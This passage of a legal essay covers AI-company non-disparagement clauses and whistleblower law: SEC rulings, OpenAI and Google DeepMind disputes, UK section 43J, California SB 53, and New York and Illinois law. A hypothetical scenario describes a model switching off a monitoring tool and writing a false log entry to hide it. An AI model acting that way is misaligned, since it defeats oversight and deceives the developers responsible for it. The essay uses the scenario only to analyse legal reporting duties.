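The numbers in this example are invented but close to what Kokotajlo faced. A former employee holds $2 million in vested equity and has signed an agreement that lets the company cancel it if she criticises the firm. Her lawyer thinks a court would refuse to enforce the term, but the lawyer could be wrong, so she puts the risk of losing the equity at 10%. Her expected loss from speaking is therefore $200,000.

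She would probably consider the risk worse than that figure implies. If the equity is most of what she owns, losing it would change her life, and few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of that even for a fair price. The calculation also leaves out what a lawsuit would cost her even if she won. Nobody is paying her to take the risk, and she bears all of it, although the public gets nearly all the benefit of a warning.

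Better legal advice can reduce the expected loss only so far. If her lawyer could bring the risk down to 1%, the expected loss would fall to $20,000, but few careful lawyers would express that much confidence about an agreement no court had considered. A written release from the company brings the expected loss close to zero. Without one, the expected loss can keep her quiet even if the company does not intend to enforce the clause or has forgotten that it exists.

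### What researchers have measured

The best evidence that void terms still change behaviour comes from agreements not to work for a competitor, which some American states, such as California, refuse to enforce. Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara surveyed about 11,500 American workers and reported in 2020 that those who had signed such an agreement were less likely to move to a competitor, whether or not their state enforced it. These workers had searched for jobs and received offers much like other workers, but they often gave the agreement as a reason for turning a competitor down.

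The survey compared people who had signed with people who hadn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A worker who is content in her job, for example, might sign anything and also stay. The workers' own explanations make it less likely that such differences fully account for the results. Those who expected their employer to sue, or a court to enforce the agreement, were more likely to say they had declined an offer because of it.

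Prescott and Starr found that most workers with an unenforceable noncompete agreement thought it was enforceable. When told the law, many corrected their beliefs and said they would be more willing to join a competitor, but the agreement still weighed on the decision for some. These workers may have felt bound by a promise, or expected a lawsuit even if they would win it. Telling employees that a clause is void may therefore not fully remove its effect.

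Research on non-disclosure agreements is more relevant to AI companies. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied laws in California, Illinois and New Jersey that stopped these agreements from covering unlawful conduct at work, such as harassment. They compared how Glassdoor reviews of employers changed in industries where non-disclosure agreements are common and in those where they are rare, and also compared these states with states that had no such law. After the laws took effect, reviewers in the affected industries rated their employers lower and disclosed more negative information, including about harassment.

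That result supports both sides. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so even people who were unlikely to be caught seem to have held back because of their contracts. But the laws worked, at least partly, so changing the law can help even when old contracts remain in place. Those laws came during the publicity around the #MeToo movement, when many workers were hearing that such agreements could not silence them. Far fewer people would hear about a court ruling that voids one former engineer's clause.

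None of these studies is about AI companies. Senior engineers can afford better legal advice than most workers in the surveys, so they should be harder to mislead about which clauses are enforceable. But ignoring a non-compete agreement lets someone take a new job, while criticising a former employer usually brings no personal benefit. I expect a void clause to deter criticism at least as strongly as it deters job changes, especially when the person could lose equity.

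### A rule against the clause itself

SEC Rule 21F-17 bans companies from impeding reports to the agency's staff. The SEC has taken the view that a company can violate the rule just by asking someone to sign an agreement that restricts such reports. It can therefore penalize a company for a clause that may keep employees silent, even if the company has never tried to enforce it in court.

The SEC's first case under its rule against impeding whistleblowers, in 2015, involved the engineering contractor KBR. When KBR investigated possible misconduct, it asked some of the employees it interviewed to sign a statement warning that they could face discipline, including dismissal, if they discussed the interview with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC said it knew of no employee who had been prevented from contacting it and no attempt by KBR to enforce the statement. It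 found a violation anyway, because employees who had to ask the company's lawyers first might decide not to report at all.

KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. It also added a sentence telling employees that they could report to government agencies without permission, and agreed to contact people in the United States who had signed the old version. This notice matters most for former employees, who would not see the new forms and might never read about an SEC settlement.

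Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company in Nebraska, settled a similar case in 2023 for $225,000. Twenty-two employees had signed separation agreements that expressly allowed them to file complaints with government agencies but made them give up any financial award they might receive for doing so. The SEC treated the loss of the award as an impediment to reporting. The case shows that an agreement can break the rule even if it permits reports, and that the rule applies to private companies, which is how most frontier developers began.

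The penalties in these two cases were small, and KBR's was less than the single employee's expected loss in the illustration above. But in January 2024, JPMorgan's securities business paid $18 million over agreements that stopped some clients from voluntarily contacting the SEC. A company's lawyers would take a fine of that size seriously, though it might still be a modest expense for a frontier developer.

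The rule is also weak because it protects only reports to the SEC. A company could comply by adding an exception for those reports to a lifetime ban on criticism, and still forbid former employees to tell anyone else that its safety work was poor. California's SB 53 has since banned contracts that prevent certain disclosures about catastrophic risk.

### The 2024 complaint against OpenAI

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to apply Rule 21F-17 to their company in the summer of 2024. Their letter, dated 1 July, made four allegations about OpenAI's agreements, listed by Luskin (2024), in *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*:

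- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements themselves were confidential, even though they contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for people who report.

Luskin worked for the law firm that represented the whistleblowers, so her article presents their side. But the allegations resemble conduct the SEC had already punished. It had penalized KBR for requiring consent and Monolith for a waiver of rewards. If the letter described the agreements accurately, OpenAI would have struggled to distinguish those cases.

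OpenAI had dropped the non-disparagement terms by the time the letter became public, but the whistleblowers still wanted it fined. Without a fine, a company could use an unlawful clause for years, withdraw it when a reporter found out, and still benefit from any silence it had gained. They also asked the SEC to make companies tell all current and former employees that improper agreements were void. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* quotes Senator Grassley's view that OpenAI's practices seemed to have a "chilling effect" on the right to report.

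There is no known enforcement action against OpenAI over these agreements. The SEC does not usually confirm investigations or explain why it closes them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found the allegations weak, gave them low priority, or considered OpenAI's changes sufficient. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's case has not shown other AI companies what penalties such agreements can bring.

OpenAI had told senators that its employee handbook allowed staff to report to any government agency. In a letter, Senator Warren's office asked which document governed if the handbook and a signed agreement conflicted, a question the complaint had left open. An employee would take a considerable risk by relying on the handbook's permission despite the threat in her agreement, because the company could rewrite the handbook without her consent.

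### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

A similar dispute broke out in Britain in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned from Google DeepMind after three years because of Google's military work. Biddle (2026) stresses in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she was objecting to contracts already in force rather than speculating about a future catastrophe. One of the contracts allows the Pentagon to use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", though it restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

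Liguori spoke to the BBC on 21 October in defiance of her contract, which she said barred her in principle from criticising the company "for the duration of my life." She also said colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Google replied that it had dedicated channels for concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

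On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and makes no exception for protected disclosures. Kirsch said he had complained about the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing had changed, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

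Liguori's interview prompted other British staff to read their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Because they had to look, some had probably not been thinking about the ban in their daily work, and a clause cannot deter someone who has forgotten it. It is much more likely to matter when an employee is about to leave or speak to a reporter and checks what she signed.

Dozens of employees discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and two of them spoke anonymously to The Washington Post. One doubted that a court would enforce the ban but thought it would still silence colleagues, because an unenforceable clause could serve only "to basically intimidate people." This is the closest to direct testimony on the effect of a probably void clause at a frontier AI company, though it comes from one person who was arguing for the clause's removal.

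On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. On 3 November a spokesperson added that Google had recently changed its terms for new hires so that the ban would end with the job. Google may have made that change before Liguori spoke, so it is hard to tell how much the protests achieved, but the promise to leavers came only nine days after her interview.

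Neither step altered the contracts that existing staff had signed, and new hires still may not disparage the company while they work there. NDTV reports that current employees wanted Google to delete the clause from existing contracts too. Deletion would matter legally, because in English law a bare promise not to enforce a contract does not change the contract. A court would probably stop Google from suing someone who had relied on the promise and spoken, since it would be unfair to let the company break it. But Google might be able to withdraw the promise by giving reasonable notice, and anyone who had not yet spoken would then be bound again. If Google signed a proper release, employees would not need to understand these rules to know whether they could speak.

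### What section 43J leaves exposed

British employees already had some protection from the clause. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void to the extent that it would stop her from making a protected disclosure. The section covers settlement agreements as well as employment contracts, and the worker cannot waive it. Section 43J applied to Kirsch's agreement even though the agreement did not mention protected disclosures.

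Because of the words "in so far as", the section removes only the part of the clause that would block a protected disclosure. To be protected, a worker must disclose information, not just an opinion or a vague accusation. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information tends to show one of several listed failures, including a crime, a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to someone's health or safety.

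The Act's conditions also depend on whom the worker tells. They are fairly easy to meet if she tells her employer or the appropriate regulator. If she goes to a newspaper, she must normally also believe that the information is substantially true and not be acting for personal gain. She must usually have told the employer or regulator first, or have a good reason for not doing so, such as a reasonable fear of retaliation. It must also be reasonable for her to go public. The Act relaxes some of these conditions for exceptionally serious failures.

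These invented examples show how the same clause could be void for one remark and valid for the next:

| What a former employee says | Likely position under section 43J |
|---|---|
| She tells a regulator that tests showed a model giving advice that could injure users, and that managers ignored them | Probably protected, so the clause is void for this report |
| She tells a newspaper the same thing | Void only if she also meets the stricter conditions for going public |
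| She writes that the safety team has lost influence | Depends on whether she gives facts that tend to show a listed failure |
| She says that it is wrong to sell AI to armed forces | Probably not protected, so the clause still applies |

It is hard to tell whether the Act protects much of what Liguori and Kirsch said. When Liguori told the BBC that she was ashamed to work at Google, she was making a moral judgment about contracts that may be lawful. Kirsch's statement that Google seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI is more factual. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* also reports his view that current models were "not robust enough" for classified military use. He could argue that using a fragile model in a military system endangers lives, and the Act covers dangers outside Britain. Google could answer that he had described a general worry and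 had no information showing that anyone was in danger, and neither side could be confident of winning.

If Google sued, it would have to prove what losses an engineer's remarks had caused, or persuade a judge to forbid her to repeat them, and English courts are cautious about restraining speech. But the losing side in an English civil case usually pays much of the winner's legal costs. The risk of having to pay Google's costs could be enough to keep someone quiet if her remarks fall in the last two rows of the table.

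Parliament has recently gone further to protect one kind of speech. From January 2027, a term in a new agreement will be void to the extent that it stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how her employer responded. The government has confirmed that this covers non-disparagement clauses, according to VWV's *NDA Restrictions In Harassment And Discrimination Cases Will Now Take Effect* (2026). The change does not apply to older agreements, and ministers may still permit some exceptions. It won't help an engineer who wants to criticise a military contract or a rushed safety test, but it shows that Parliament can protect speech on a subject without making workers first determine whether each remark is a protected disclosure.

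### When the company does enforce the clause

Former employees who fear enforcement can point to the case of Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta). She left in 2017 with a severance agreement that contained a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a highly critical memoir of her years at the company, and Meta immediately went to arbitration.

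An emergency arbitrator ruled the day after publication. He found that Meta was likely to win its claim that she had broken the agreement, and ordered her to stop promoting the book, stop disparaging the company, and stop further publication as far as she could control it. He did not decide whether the book was true, and did not need to, because a non-disparagement clause also forbids true criticism.

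The order did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book, and the attempt to stop it probably helped it become a bestseller. If Meta wanted to keep the allegations from the public, it failed badly. Companies therefore have a good practical reason not to enforce these clauses against people whom the press will notice, and Google may have had this in mind in October 2026.

Wynn-Williams could not publicise her own book, even as Meta disputed its contents in public. In September 2025 the British politician Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said that she had entered into the agreement voluntarily and that it had so far not made her pay anything under it. Both statements can be true, since legal fees and the prospect of a large debt can ruin someone before she pays any damages.

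She could still legally take her concerns to officials. She had filed a whistleblower complaint with the SEC before the book appeared, and in April 2025 she testified before a Senate subcommittee. But the rule that protected her complaint did not cover her memoir. Her clause may also have been enforceable, because she had accepted it in exchange for severance money and wrote mostly for the general public.

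After this case, an AI researcher with a similar agreement can no longer assume that a large technology company would be too embarrassed to act. In the earlier illustration, if she raises her estimated chance of losing $2 million from 10% to 15%, her expected loss grows by $100,000 under the same contract.

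## What American law protects, and what it leaves to the contract

An American employee can avoid much of that risk if a statute protects her report, because the company may not punish her for it, whatever she has signed. The main protections for staff in California are in two parts of the state's Labor Code. Section 1102.5 has long protected reports of lawbreaking in every industry. Sections 1107 to 1107.2, added by SB 53, also protect some employees of AI companies who report dangers even when no law has been broken.

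### The general rule in California

Section 1102.5 protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*, an employer may not have a rule or policy that stops her from giving that information to:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
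- a person with authority over her;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body that is conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

The section also forbids retaliation. An employee does not have to prove that anyone broke the law. She is protected even if finding and reporting problems is her job, so a company cannot argue that a safety engineer's report was unprotected because it was routine work. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that the law protects a report even if the person who receives it already knew about the violation.

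The section does not mention journalists or outside evaluators, and it does not cover dangers that break no law. Under its exception for trade secrets, an employer may still enforce rules that keep them confidential and act against employees who break those rules (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*). An AI company could claim that almost any test result is a trade secret. If an engineer gave such a result to an official in confidence, the 2016 federal immunity would protect her from being sued for it, but it does not expressly protect her job.

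### What SB 53 adds for safety staff

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Section 1107.1 contains the main protection, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from disclosing information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem she reports. Nor may it retaliate against her for doing so. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows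 either a violation of SB 53's rules for developers or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk.

The words "enter into" make the contract itself unlawful, so a company that asks a covered employee to sign a ban on such reports breaks the law even if it never enforces the ban. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 works in much the same way. Section 1107.1 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making reports protected by section 1102.5. Other employees have a weaker argument against such contracts, since section 1102.5 prohibits rules, regulations and policies but does not mention contracts. SB 53 has no trade-secret exception like the one in section 1102.5.

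A risk is catastrophic only if it is foreseeable and material, and only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
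- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 1107.2, a fall in the value of equity is not property damage, so an engineer who fears only that a scandal would reduce her company's valuation by $1 billion would not be reporting a catastrophic risk.

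Companies must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a permanent notice at work, with an equivalent for new and remote staff, or send a written notice at least once a year and make sure each person acknowledges it. This should help people who would otherwise obey clauses no court would enforce. But a company that sends individual notices first has to decide who is covered, and someone who receives nothing may wrongly conclude that she has no protection at all.

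Large frontier developers must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with good faith but not reasonable cause could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section 1107.1. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, points out this mismatch and adds that the law does not expressly stop companies from trying to identify her.

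The law is also unclear about people who have left. Exit agreements bind former employees, but SB 53 refers only to employees. If a covered employee, before her last day, signs an agreement that bans her from reporting to the Attorney General, the company has arguably entered into an unlawful contract. It is less clear whether she can sue if the company retaliates a year later.

When SB 53 conflicts with the terms of a frontier developer's contract with a federal body, the contract terms prevail. If a Pentagon contract barred staff from telling California's Attorney General about a classified system, they could lose the state's protection for that disclosure, even though they were not party to the contract.

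### How a company's own words become reportable

SB 53 has its broadest effect on employees through the duties it places on companies. Section 1102.5 protects reports of any violation of a state statute, so every employee, including those who don't work on safety, may report a breach of these duties. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside the covered group.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Suppose a large developer announces that its safeguards have stopped a model from helping with biological weapons, and a software engineer has seen test results that show the opposite. She can now report the announcement itself, but before 2026 she would have had to find some other law that it broke, perhaps one on fraud. LawAI says this allows employees to correct their companies' public safety claims for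 the first time, though only in reports to government.

The company does not violate this rule if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. She may not know what the executives had read before they approved it. But she only needs reasonable cause to believe that they broke the law, so she should keep the protection even if there was an innocent explanation that she could not have known about.

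The same applies to a failure to report a critical safety incident and to a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. But the company writes that framework and can change it, so it helps determine which reports the statute protects. It has 30 days to publish a material change with a justification. If it drops a promise to run a certain test before release, skipping the test no longer violates the framework, and an employee who objects has lost her clearest ground for a protected report.

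### One incident and five possible recipients

Imagine a safety engineer in San Francisco who reads logs from a model doing ordinary coding work. The model appears to have switched off a monitoring tool and then written a false log entry to hide this. Under California's SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring is a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company discovered the event 20 days ago and had 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the engineer has good reason to think it did not.

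The engineer is a covered employee. The table gives the likely answers under sections 1102.5 and 1107.1, first for the original facts and then with one fact changed at a time.

| Whom she tells | Covered employee, unreported incident | Independent contractor, same incident | Covered employee, danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Not protected | Protected if it is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
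| The Attorney General | Protected | Not protected | Protected on the same condition |
| The Office of Emergency Services | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| A third-party evaluator | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

If she had gone to the Attorney General on day five, before the company had missed its deadline, she would have needed to show reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. That is much harder to show than a missed deadline.

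She may also struggle to find out whether the company has reported the incident. These reports are exempt from California's public records law, and SB 53 does not require the company to tell its staff about them. LawAI thinks companies now have a reason to tell staff anyway, because employees who know about a report are less likely to send the Attorney General a redundant one.

Section 1107.1 does not list the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient of protected disclosures, although the office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee can still report a violation to the office under section 1102.5, because the office is a government agency. SB 53 also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the office, but that permission does not protect an employee from being dismissed for reporting.

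California presumes that a worker is an employee, even if her contract calls her a contractor, and the company usually has to show otherwise. Section 1102.5 also covers some companies that get workers from a staffing firm. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, which advises employers, suggests that AI companies review their suppliers' contracts for this reason. A person who works full time for one developer through a staffing agency may therefore have a claim, while a consultant with her own business and several clients probably does not.

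Telling an outside evaluator could be the quickest way for the engineer to check their reading of the logs, but neither section protects that disclosure. The evaluator's staff also lack protection. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators cut protections for evaluation organisations from the bill at the last minute. An evaluator that finds a serious danger may have promised in its contract not to tell anyone except the developer, which can ignore the warning.

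If she goes to a journalist, what happens depends mostly on her contract and the company's policies. The company can treat the conversation as a leak and dismiss her. Another California law, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, may help her with the contract. It restricts non-disparagement terms that stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct that they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. She could argue that hiding a reportable incident is such an act. But the legislature was mainly concerned with harassment and discrimination, and I would not advise her to risk her savings on being the first to test this argument.

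She could also sue for wrongful dismissal on the ground that firing her violated public policy. Luskin (2025) thinks this older claim gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds (*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). The claim is most useful to someone who reported to an official and can cite a statute. A court might be less sympathetic to someone who gave confidential files to a newspaper instead of using the Attorney General's hotline.

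### Whether SB 53's limits make sense

The catastrophic-risk threshold has attracted the most criticism. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not justify a warning under this part of the law, and knows of no precedent for the number in other states' whistleblower laws. Engineers can rarely estimate how many people a new kind of failure might kill, so the threshold may keep people who are right to worry from speaking up. Luskin writes that employees would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, and that a good-faith belief would not be enough. The law's text is somewhat less demanding, because the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists but does not have to prove it.

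The single-incident rule excludes dangers that build up gradually. If a model gave hundreds of people fatal medical advice over a year, no single conversation would cause close to 50 deaths. The law also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, however much damage it does, unless the risk fits another of the three categories.

California's legislators chose these limits after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom then convened the group of experts whose report shaped SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor, with "a very light-touch approach" based on transparency. In the Act's findings, the legislature said that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that later legislation may need to cover them. In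 *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the governor's office presented the law as a way to protect the public while continuing to encourage innovation.

That explains why a company with a small model should not have to write a catastrophe plan. It is a weaker reason for denying protection to an engineer at a large company who warns of 30 deaths, since keeping her on costs the company almost nothing. Defenders of the threshold can answer that lowering it would turn more ordinary disputes about product quality into whistleblower cases, and that product-safety and consumer laws already cover many gradual harms. If the harm breaks one of those laws, section 1102.5 applies. Warnings about serious dangers that are lawful and fall short of a catastrophe remain unprotected.

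The limit to covered employees is easier to defend, because people who manage these risks are more likely to understand what they have seen. LawAI counts better-informed reports as an advantage of the rule. But it is unclear who is covered. The employee provisions count theft of model weights that causes property loss as a critical safety incident, although the rules for companies require such a theft to cause death or bodily injury. On LawAI's broad reading, anyone responsible for information security could therefore be covered, while a narrow reading might include only part of the safety team. An engineer needs to know which reading is correct before she speaks up, but a court may not decide until after she has been dismissed.

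Excluding contractors is harder to justify. LawAI notes that companies often give them safety work such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. If a contractor finds a dangerous failure during a short engagement, the company can decline to renew her contract, which is easier than dismissing an employee and leaves less evidence of its reasons. Excluding independent businesses does fit California's Labor Code, most of which concerns employees, and a consultant with other clients depends less on one company than an employee does, but neither point helps a contractor who reports a failure and wants more work from the same company.

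The penalty for violating California's whistleblower protections is small. LawAI says the state can fine an employer up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large developer under SB 53. By comparison, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation of SB 53's transparency and reporting duties.

Supporters of the present rule can point out that a company risks more than the fine. An employee who wins her case can recover her legal fees. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating before the case is over. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees, and the order stays in force while the company appeals. Greenberg Traurig says that covered employees can also claim damages. Luskin, however, says that section 1107.1 does not spell out back pay, compensatory damages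 or punitive damages, and she predicts expensive disputes over what a court can award. She adds that SB 53 does not forbid arbitration agreements, so an employee may have to take those disputes to private arbitration.

Ganz and Koch make a different criticism that would apply even if California protected everyone. SB 53 requires companies to assess catastrophic risks, but mostly requires them to report specific incidents only after something has gone wrong. An employee who sees a disaster coming has to decide whether to risk her career by speaking up, and she may doubt that officials will understand her. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but they do not say how many people answered. They also report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI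 expert, which seems a sensible first step.

### New York and Illinois

New York's general law already avoids some of SB 53's gaps. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects current and former employees, and JD Supra's *As a New York employer, what do I need to know* explains that amendments extended it to independent contractors. Before those amendments, a worker was protected only if her employer had actually broken the law and the violation endangered the public. She is now protected if she reasonably believes that what she reports either broke the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

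An engineer in OpenAI's New York office could therefore warn a public body about a lawful danger to ten people, while a colleague in the same job in San Francisco probably could not. But section 740 usually requires her to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions for when she reasonably believes that the employer would destroy evidence, or that a supervisor already knows and will not act. California has no similar requirement.

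New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers much the same developers as SB 53 but gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier version contained its own protections for employees, described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), but the final Act has none. Section 740 provides most of the missing protection because breaches of the RAISE Act will be breaches of law, and the shorter deadline means that an unreported incident becomes a violation sooner. Unlike SB 53, neither the RAISE Act nor Section 740 expressly forbids contracts that prevent reports.

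Illinois has combined the two approaches. Its SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's rules on covered employees, contracts, notices and the anonymous channel. California's SB 53 requires the same channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois one goes beyond California's approach. Illinois differs from California in its general Whistleblower Act, which lets any employee report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety if she believes in good faith that it exists.

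| | California | New York from January 2027 | Illinois from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report a violation | Any employee | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Any employee |
| Who may report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees, for catastrophic risks | Anyone section 740 protects | Any employee |
| Must she try to tell the employer first? | No | Usually, before going to a public body | No |
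| Express ban on AI company contracts that block reports | Yes, for covered employees | No | Yes, for covered employees |
| Company's usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

Read literally, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would protect an employee who told a journalist about an unreported incident, though this has attracted little notice. The amended Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation against an employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith, and that provision does not list any permitted recipients. A court might limit it to the recipients named elsewhere in the Act, but legislators chose not to repeat that list when they could easily have done so.

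The Whistleblower Act also protects reports to a supervisor in an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor makes the employer aware of the report. An Illinois engineer could argue that this covers reports to a manager at an outside evaluation organisation, but the engineer in San Francisco has no equivalent argument.

SB 315 also contains a cross-reference error. It exempts covered employees' reports from the state's freedom-of-information law, but it refers to reports made under section 30, while the employee protections are in section 20. A court would probably correct the mistake, but a person deciding whether to send confidential information to the state may not want to rely on that. SB 315 also gives employees no right to sue for violations, and its list of civil penalties does not mention retaliation. An Illinois employee would have to sue under the Whistleblower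 Act instead.

Few employees can choose among these laws. State employment law usually depends on where a person works, so an engineer who builds a model in San Francisco does not gain rights under New York law when the company sells that model in New York.

### Securities law before and after a stock-market listing

Federal law has no general rule for AI employees, so they must fit their warnings into statutes about other subjects. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of SEC rules to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a person with authority over them. Luskin points out that employees who win their cases can get their jobs back with the same seniority, plus back pay with interest and special damages.

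The Act mainly covers companies with publicly traded securities and the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts. It therefore protects American staff at Alphabet and Meta, but not ordinarily those at a privately held developer. OpenAI's confidential filing for an initial public offering in June 2026 does not by itself give its employees that protection, which they would gain once the offering made the company subject to the SEC's public reporting rules.

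A stock market listing would matter because the company would regularly describe its risks to investors. Suppose the company tells investors that it closely monitors its most capable models, and an engineer knows that the monitoring failed for a month. If she reasonably believes that the statement deceives shareholders, she can tell her manager and claim protection under Sarbanes-Oxley. The protection depends on a gap between what the company knows and what it tells investors, because an honest description of the failure would not have deceived anyone.

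Sarbanes-Oxley would also override more of her contract. Nobody can waive its protections by agreement, and an employer cannot use an arbitration clause signed before the dispute to keep her claim out of court. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of private contractors that work for public companies. An employee of an outside evaluator might therefore have a claim against the evaluator if it punished her for reporting fraud by a listed AI company it worked for.

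The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to private companies too. It offers double back pay and a longer period to sue, and Luskin notes that it sets no monetary threshold for the harm. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act's retaliation provision protects only employees who reported to the SEC before the retaliation. It therefore does not protect an engineer at a private developer who tells only her manager about a misleading statement to investors, although most company policies encourage her to tell her manager first. Federal appeals courts have also sent Dodd-Frank retaliation claims to arbitration, because the arbitration ban in Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover them.

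### Labour law and severance agreements

The National Labor Relations Act lets most private-sector employees act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. They may discuss these matters with journalists as well as with each other, so the law sometimes protects speech that SB 53 leaves to the contract.

The most relevant decision on exit agreements is *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered severance agreements to 11 employees it was laying off. The agreements forbade them to disparage the hospital or reveal what the agreements said. The National Labor Relations Board decided that merely offering such broad restrictions was unlawful because they could deter employees from exercising their rights under the National Labor Relations Act. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without adopting the Board's wider reasoning.

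An AI company that offered every departing engineer the same lifetime ban on criticism would be taking a legal risk under *McLaren Macomb*. But only the Board's general counsel can prosecute a violation, and in February 2025 the acting general counsel withdrew the guidance that had encouraged a broad reading of the decision. The withdrawal left the decision in place but made the outcome depend more on who holds the office. The Board also often reverses earlier rulings when its membership changes.

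The Act would not help many senior researchers anyway, because it excludes supervisors, managers and independent contractors. It protects the employees it covers only when they act over their own working conditions. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed a television station to dismiss technicians who had distributed leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention their pay dispute. In 2004 the Board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because their complaint was about the patients.

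An AI engineer who tells a reporter that the model is unsafe for users is in a similar position to those nurses. She would have a better claim if she and her colleagues complained together that managers had cut the safety team's staff and were making the rest work excessive hours. A company could therefore write a severance agreement that allows discussion of working conditions but still forbids criticism of its models.

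### What federal preemption would remove

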